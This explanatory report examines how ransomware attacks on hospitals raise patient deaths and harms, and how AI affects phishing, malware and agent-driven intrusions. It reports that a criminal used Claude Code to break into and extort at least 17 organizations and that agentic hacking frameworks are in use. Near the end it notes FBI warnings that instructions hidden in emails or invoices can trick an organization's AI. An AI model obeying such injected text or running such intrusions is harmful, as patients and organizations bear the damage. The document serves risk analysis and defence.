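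However, the working paper does not rule out an effect on deaths within 30 days. Its range extends to 1.17 points, so the effect could be as large as the 0.77-point increase in hospital deaths. An effect of this size is harder to detect over 30 days because more people die in that period than in the hospital, often for reasons unrelated to the attack. The published study's abstract and appendix give mortality effects only for deaths in the hospital, so they do not show whether deaths within 30 days increased.

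*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients from 2016 through 2021, or about one a month. An earlier calculation, reported by SecureWorld, put the toll at 42 to 67. Dividing each of these four numbers by the matching mortality estimate gives about 5,400 patients, so the toll rose because the estimated risk went up, not because the researchers counted more patients. The range of 69 to 76 reflects only the choice of comparison group. With statistical uncertainty included, the 1.27-point estimate is compatible with about 20 to about 115 deaths.

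The study covers only patients in traditional Medicare, so it leaves out those in private Medicare plans, most adults under 65 and nearly all children, including babies like Nicko Silar. The true death toll across all ages is probably higher, but simply scaling up the Medicare count would not give a reliable estimate, because younger patients are less likely to die in the hospital. The count also excludes anyone who arrived after the attack began. In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found that the death rate for patients admitted in the first week rose by about half a percentage point, but they warn that the changing mix of patients makes that figure harder to interpret.

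### Neighboring hospitals

Patients turned away from an attacked hospital usually end up at another one nearby. The most detailed account of what happens there comes from San Diego, where ransomware hit a system of four hospitals on May 1, 2021, and disrupted it for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) does not name the victim, but Michigan Public (2023) identified it as Scripps Health from the time and place. The study covers 19,857 visits to two emergency departments run by a different system, over the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after.

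| At the two neighboring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space, in minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The departments were more crowded, and patients who needed a bed spent a median of almost 14 hours there, up from about 10. Stroke patients did not wait longer for a brain scan or clot-dissolving drugs, even though their number doubled. Staff seem to have prioritized the most urgent cases while others waited or gave up. Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths. They also had no comparison city, and daily visits stayed well above the earlier level after the attack ended, so some of the increase probably had another cause.

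Abouk and Powell (2024) found the same pattern across California in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, which covers disruptive attacks on hospitals from 2014 to 2020. According to McGee, emergency visits and admissions fell temporarily at the targeted hospitals, and emergency visits rose at those nearby. Because the study covers several attacks, a coincidence in one city cannot explain the result.

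A 2024 study by Pham and colleagues, also from San Diego, reported a far more alarming effect. Straw and colleagues recount that, among people whose hearts stopped outside a hospital and who were taken to facilities near the attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. A delay of minutes can kill such a patient, so some harm is plausible. But few people have a cardiac arrest in one area in one month, and a single good outcome among 22 patients would give 4.5%. With numbers that small, two or three more survivors would change the rate substantially. The result is a reason to study cardiac arrests during other attacks, but it is a poor guide to how many people die in a typical attack.

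McGlave and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths at neighboring hospitals across all the attacks in their data. For patients already in other hospitals in the same regional market, the estimated increase was 0.13 points, with a range from slightly below zero to about 0.4. For the single nearest hospital, the estimate was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out an increase of nearly a point.

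These findings can all be true. A patient already admitted to a neighboring hospital has a doctor and a treatment plan, and may be little affected by a crowded emergency department. The people at risk are those still in an ambulance. The working paper also checked patients admitted to neighboring hospitals during the first week and again found no increase in deaths. But people with cardiac arrests are a tiny share of all admissions, so even a large effect on them could disappear in the average, which also excludes those who die before admission.

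Most of this evidence comes from places where patients have other hospitals nearby, such as San Diego County, which has several large hospital systems. According to research summarized by Straw and colleagues, the distance and travel time to the nearest hospital still operating were four to seven times greater for attacked rural hospitals than for urban ones. Diverted rural patients therefore lose more time, and the national average is a poor measure of their risk.

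### WannaCry and the English health service

In May 2017 a ransomware program called WannaCry infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Two analyses reached different conclusions about deaths.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with a normal baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day, but the researchers found no difference in deaths. They counted only deaths in emergency departments, however, so they would have missed any increase on the wards, where the American study found one. The attack was also halted in less than 24 hours, and hospitals recovered fairly quickly.

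*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* examined whether hospitals did better when they could see family doctors' records. It reported in passing that hospitals more affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017, by about 7 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). An index of 100 usually means the expected number of deaths, so 7 points would be 7% more deaths over a whole year. If the figure compares affected hospitals with unaffected ones, deaths during a one-week disruption would have had to reach almost five times the usual number to explain it, and nobody reported such a rise. More likely, hospitals with old computers also had other problems that raised their death rates. Ghafur and colleagues' result is more believable, but it shows only that a brief attack did not measurably increase deaths in emergency departments.

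Yearly figures can also understate harm. Straw and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues that compared years with and without a ransomware attack and found no difference in mortality or length of stay. An increase lasting a week or two could easily be too small to show in an annual average, but the study would also have found no difference if the hospital had coped well.

### Harm that death rates miss

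Most patients harmed by an attack do not die during it. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, published up to July 2026, and listed 132 distinct harms to patients. In one hospital's cancer service, outpatient visits fell 41% right after an attack, and visits for infusions such as chemotherapy fell 63%. A 2021 attack in Ireland interrupted radiation treatment for five patients described in one study, and tumor cells can grow back during such a gap. Among patients with hip fractures, the share who developed pressure ulcers in the hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterward. If a missed scan or delayed treatment shortens someone's life, the death may come years later, and studies of in-hospital mortality will not include it.

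The review cannot show how common these harms are, because it counts kinds of harm and most of the studies behind it describe a single attack. The researchers also collected 184 reports from Reddit, including accounts of deaths that staff blamed on broken phones and pagers. They removed posts by bots but could not check whether the stories were true. They looked on Reddit because hospitals normally record safety incidents on the same computers that an attack disables. Some staff also wrote that managers had discouraged them from reporting problems.

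Surveys of hospital employees are weaker evidence, though news reports often quote them. The Ponemon Institute ran one in 2021 for Censinet, a security company that sells products for managing cyber risk. According to The HIPAA Journal, 22% of the respondents, who worked in IT and IT security, believed that ransomware had increased deaths. Few people in those jobs see their hospital's death rates, and even a doctor who does could not tell a rise of one point from ordinary variation without a comparison group. The 22% measures opinion, not the share of hospitals where more patients died.

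Harm may also continue after the computers are working again. According to Krebs on Security (2019), researchers at Vanderbilt University compared more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. They linked breaches to higher death rates among heart patients in the months and years afterward, and suggested that the security measures hospitals adopted after a breach were slowing care. If so, badly designed login controls could injure patients. But the federal breach list they used includes lost laptops and employees looking at records without permission, so the finding may not apply to ransomware.

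No one has yet measured the long-term effects of ransomware on rural hospitals and on safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Hannah Neprash, who co-wrote *Hacked to Pieces*, is leading a $2.4 million study of these effects, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026). Her team will again use Medicare records and will also ask physicians at attacked hospitals what helped them keep treating patients.

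## What AI adds to each stage of an attack

AI could help ransomware gangs write phishing messages, produce malicious software and break into computer systems. Researchers have demonstrated all three, and criminals have used AI for at least the last two. How much difference this makes is disputed, since gangs were already stopping care at hospitals without AI.

### Phishing

Tests show that AI can write phishing messages about as well as professionals can. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into groups and had an AI system research the members of one group online and write each a tailored email. In that group, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic messages. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in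 Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written messages sent from inside the organization did as well as ones by communications professionals. But click rates depend heavily on the audience and the message. When Heiding and Reuters tried AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked.

Two studies from 2026 measured people's judgments of AI-written messages rather than their clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had written using details of their jobs. The participants knew the emails were simulated, and said they would open the link 36.9% of the time. The emails had four levels of personal detail, from the workplace alone to a named coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised the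 odds of that answer by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the least personal emails to the most personal. However, wrong or vague details made people suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

Hospitals usually respond to phishing by training their staff, which seems to achieve little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, in which more than 19,500 employees were sent simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw a training page, except for a control group, who saw only an error message. Training cut the average failure rate by just 2%, partly because few people read the lesson. More than half of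 the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Dull messages fooled 1–2% of recipients, while the best fooled more than 30%. Over half the staff clicked at least once during the trial. The trial did not test AI-written emails, but its results suggest that a tool that produces convincing emails cheaply could easily outweigh the benefit of training.

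Still, attackers may already be persuasive enough without AI. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of clicking, an attacker who writes to 500 employees will get at least one click more than 99% of the time. Better messages matter more when the attacker is targeting one particular person, such as a network administrator, or when filters stop mass mailings. A click also doesn't guarantee access, since some forms of multifactor authentication work only on the genuine website and can protect a password login even after an employee has been fooled.

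Nobody knows how many of the phishing emails that reach hospitals are AI-generated, because there is no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a well-written email.

### Malware

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, New York University, 2025) describes a prototype that contains instructions in ordinary language instead of finished malicious code. A language model writes the code once the program is running on a computer. The researchers used models that anyone can download, and they report that such models can survey a machine, pick out sensitive files, produce working ransomware components and write a ransom note that refers to the victim's own data. The code differs on every run, which makes it harder for security software to recognize.

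The prototype covers only the middle of an attack. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had access to the machine, and they left out spreading through the network, evading security software, negotiating and collecting the money. Without spreading, an attacker has infected only one office computer, so the prototype falls well short of an AI that could shut down a hospital by itself.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The New York University team then said that the program was theirs and that they had uploaded it during testing. News reports often say that ESET mistook this university project for criminal malware, which is mostly right, although ESET had said from the start that PromptLock looked like a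 proof of concept or unfinished work and that it had not seen anyone attacked with it.

In the same month, Anthropic reported a real criminal case. It had banned a user who built ransomware with help from its Claude models and sold it online for $400 to $1,200, apparently without the skill to write it alone. Ransomware-as-a-service already lets affiliates attack hospitals without writing any software, so this changes less than it might seem to.

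Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Critical infrastructure includes hospitals, as Computer Weekly notes. But a single attack on a water company would fulfil the forecast, so it is weak evidence of the risk to any given hospital.

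### Attacks run by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out steps towards a goal using connected tools. Agents could change ransomware more than AI-written emails or code could, because breaking into a network and moving through it takes skilled people many hours.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates AI. The institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability."

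The documented case closest to hospitals is one that Anthropic reported in August 2025. It said a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped find vulnerable systems, break into them and sort through the stolen files. It also analyzed victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the extortion notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. This was data extortion without encryption. Anthropic did not name the victims, and outsiders cannot check its account.

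Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate the work, and no longer for their technical skill.

In fall 2026 governments began to report such attacks as a general problem. Many involve "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers use to probe networks and that criminals and state-backed hackers have adopted. The operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the hacking tools, reads the results and chooses the next move. It can do this against many targets at once. The best-known framework, ARTEX, came out in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

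The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13. In CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated November 30, the agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. On December 5 came the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order requires the term, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

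It is hard to tell from these warnings how much damage the attackers did. As The Hacker News points out, CISA gave no count and did not separate attempted attacks from successful ones, and the FBI named no victims. Two campaigns described by security companies give a better idea. In one, a group aligned with the Chinese state had AI agents try to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' cloud accounts. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization, which shows how fast agents can work. In the other, a China-based group went after more than 200 organizations and planted malware at nine, a success rate below 5%. That shows most targets can still keep such attackers out, although nine break-ins is a lot for one campaign.

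People still chose the targets and oversaw the work in the campaigns documented so far. CISA also says that AI tools change only the speed and number of attempts, not attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. Patching, multifactor authentication and network segmentation therefore remain the right defenses, but hospitals that have never managed to put them in place are still exposed.

None of these reports identifies an AI-run ransomware attack on a hospital. The Anthropic case comes closest, but a person directed it, and it did not involve ransomware in the strict sense.

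### How many attacks involve AI

A 2026 survey by the security company Semperis recorded whether ransomware victims believed AI was involved in their attacks. CBS News reported it as showing "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks," one of two widely repeated figures that suggest AI is already behind most ransomware. A victim may know that an intruder got in with a stolen password, but usually cannot tell whether a person or a program tried it. People who have read for a year that criminals use AI will tend to assume that their own attackers did. The question is also broad enough to cover both a gang that used AI to correct the grammar of its ransom note and one that let an AI agent run the attack.

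The other figure, 80%, came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security. They attributed roughly 80% of about 2,800 ransomware incidents to attackers who used AI. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper counted almost every large gang as an AI user without evidence, and MIT withdrew it.

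The two numbers are close, but neither confirms the other. One comes from a poll of victims and the other from a heavily criticized classification, and companies that sell protection against cyberattacks were involved in both. The true share could be high or low. According to the NCSC's annual review, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and deception (Constantin, 2026, *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*), but if AI tools use the same techniques as people, this does not show that people carried out those attacks.

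In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and that it would raise the global ransomware threat. But the Health Management Academy's count of attacks that disrupted care at US hospitals fell by more than 40% between 2023 and 2025. The forecast could still have been right overall, since it covered all cyberattacks and the count covers one sector in one country, but applying it to US hospitals would have meant expecting more disruption than occurred.

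Early in November 2026, officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. But on November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The Academy's count stops at the end of September, so it cannot show whether the rise has reached hospitals.

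In the same November post, the NCSC said that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. This is compatible with its forecast for 2028. The agency also expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Even attacks that are preventable in principle can succeed against a hospital whose scanner runs on software that nobody updates.

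### Why hospitals could suffer more

The simplest reason to expect more harm is that AI can make more attempts, even if it attacks no better than people do. A human team has to choose which networks are worth its time, but an AI agent can try them all, including forgotten servers that no one would have bothered to look for.

Hospitals would also have less time to react. The gang that attacked Change Healthcare spent nine days in its systems before encrypting them, so in principle the company had time to notice. If an intruder can gain privileged access in three hours, a small hospital with no security staff on duty at night may not learn of the attack until its computers stop working. The FBI therefore advises organizations to automate containment, so that a system cuts off stolen credentials and isolates infected machines without waiting for a person. This advice is particularly difficult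 for hospitals to follow, because a false alarm that disconnects the laboratory can delay a transfusion.

AI may make smaller hospitals worth attacking. A gang that spends $50,000 of skilled labor on each attack and gets paid one time in five needs ransoms above $250,000 to profit. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the gang can profit from ransoms above $25,000. These numbers are invented, but Raz and colleagues make the same argument, that automation would let criminals go after victims previously not worth the effort. Until 2021, the hospitals that criminals attacked were larger and less often rural than other hospitals. A shift towards small rural hospitals would be disproportionately dangerous for the number of patients involved, because an ambulance turned away from one may have to drive much farther.

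AI could also increase the harm by helping gangs disable neighboring hospitals at the same time, though this is an inference that no study has tested. When ransomware closes one emergency department, its neighbors take most of the patients, as they did in San Diego in 2021. If an automated campaign disabled those neighbors too, their own patients and the diverted ones would all need somewhere else to go. Studies of single attacks would understate this harm because they measured it while the neighbors were still working. Attackers can already do this without AI. WannaCry disrupted about 80 English hospital trusts in 2017, many of them without infecting their computers, and an attack on a shared supplier can also affect many hospitals at once. AI would make such a situation more likely only if it let gangs break into several separate hospital systems in the same few days.

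### What holds attackers back

After breaking in, a gang still has to negotiate with each victim, supply a working decryption key, and turn cryptocurrency into money it can spend without getting caught. If these jobs still need people, a gang that breaks into ten times as many hospitals will not collect ten times as many ransoms. Payments can even fall while attacks continue. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments dropped from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024.

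This limits gangs' income more than it protects their victims, because the damage to patients begins when the computers stop, whether or not anyone answers the ransom note. AI can also take over some of the work, as it did when Claude helped to set demands in the 2025 extortion case. Laundering money looks harder to automate, because it depends on exchanges and intermediaries willing to handle stolen funds.

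Police have disrupted several large gangs, but the results for hospitals have been mixed. The FBI seized websites belonging to ALPHV in December 2023. According to a US government advisory, the gang's administrator responded by encouraging affiliates to attack hospitals, and two months later ALPHV hit Change Healthcare. Automation may make policing even harder if it lets a few people do the work of a large gang, because police would have fewer members to arrest or turn into informants.

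AI companies can refuse to help and ban users, as Anthropic did, but these safeguards cover only the models they control. Raz and colleagues used downloadable models partly because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware, and they met only a few refusals. The NCSC says that today's attackers combine hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Removing the frameworks has not worked well either. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, no longer carried ARTEX after October 8, but a web survey through November 24 found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which had first appeared after October 8. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

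Defenders can use AI too. In Britain, a government project called DROMOS used AI to search official networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities," Martin reports. The government is also putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks. The NCSC thinks defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the network and can change it. Current attack tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect.

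But the same agency says in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, whereas a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on the system that dispenses drugs. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. AI tools can also give attackers a new way in. The FBI notes that attackers can hide instructions in an email or invoice to trick an organization's AI into taking unauthorized actions. It says any system that reads such material should be unable to change records without a person's approval. Hospitals that let AI handle incoming messages would need to apply that rule to patients' charts.

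Finding flaws also helps only those who can fix them. Technology companies now repair hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system used in many servers and devices, recently patched more than a thousand in a month. Well-staffed companies benefit from these fixes, but each batch adds to the backlog at a hospital that must take a machine out of use to update it. Attackers can also learn from each published fix what to look for in machines that have not received it. In December the NCSC urged organizations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies. Few hospitals could do that for an infusion pump attached to a patient. They would first need newer equipment, spare machines and more technicians, which AI does not supply.
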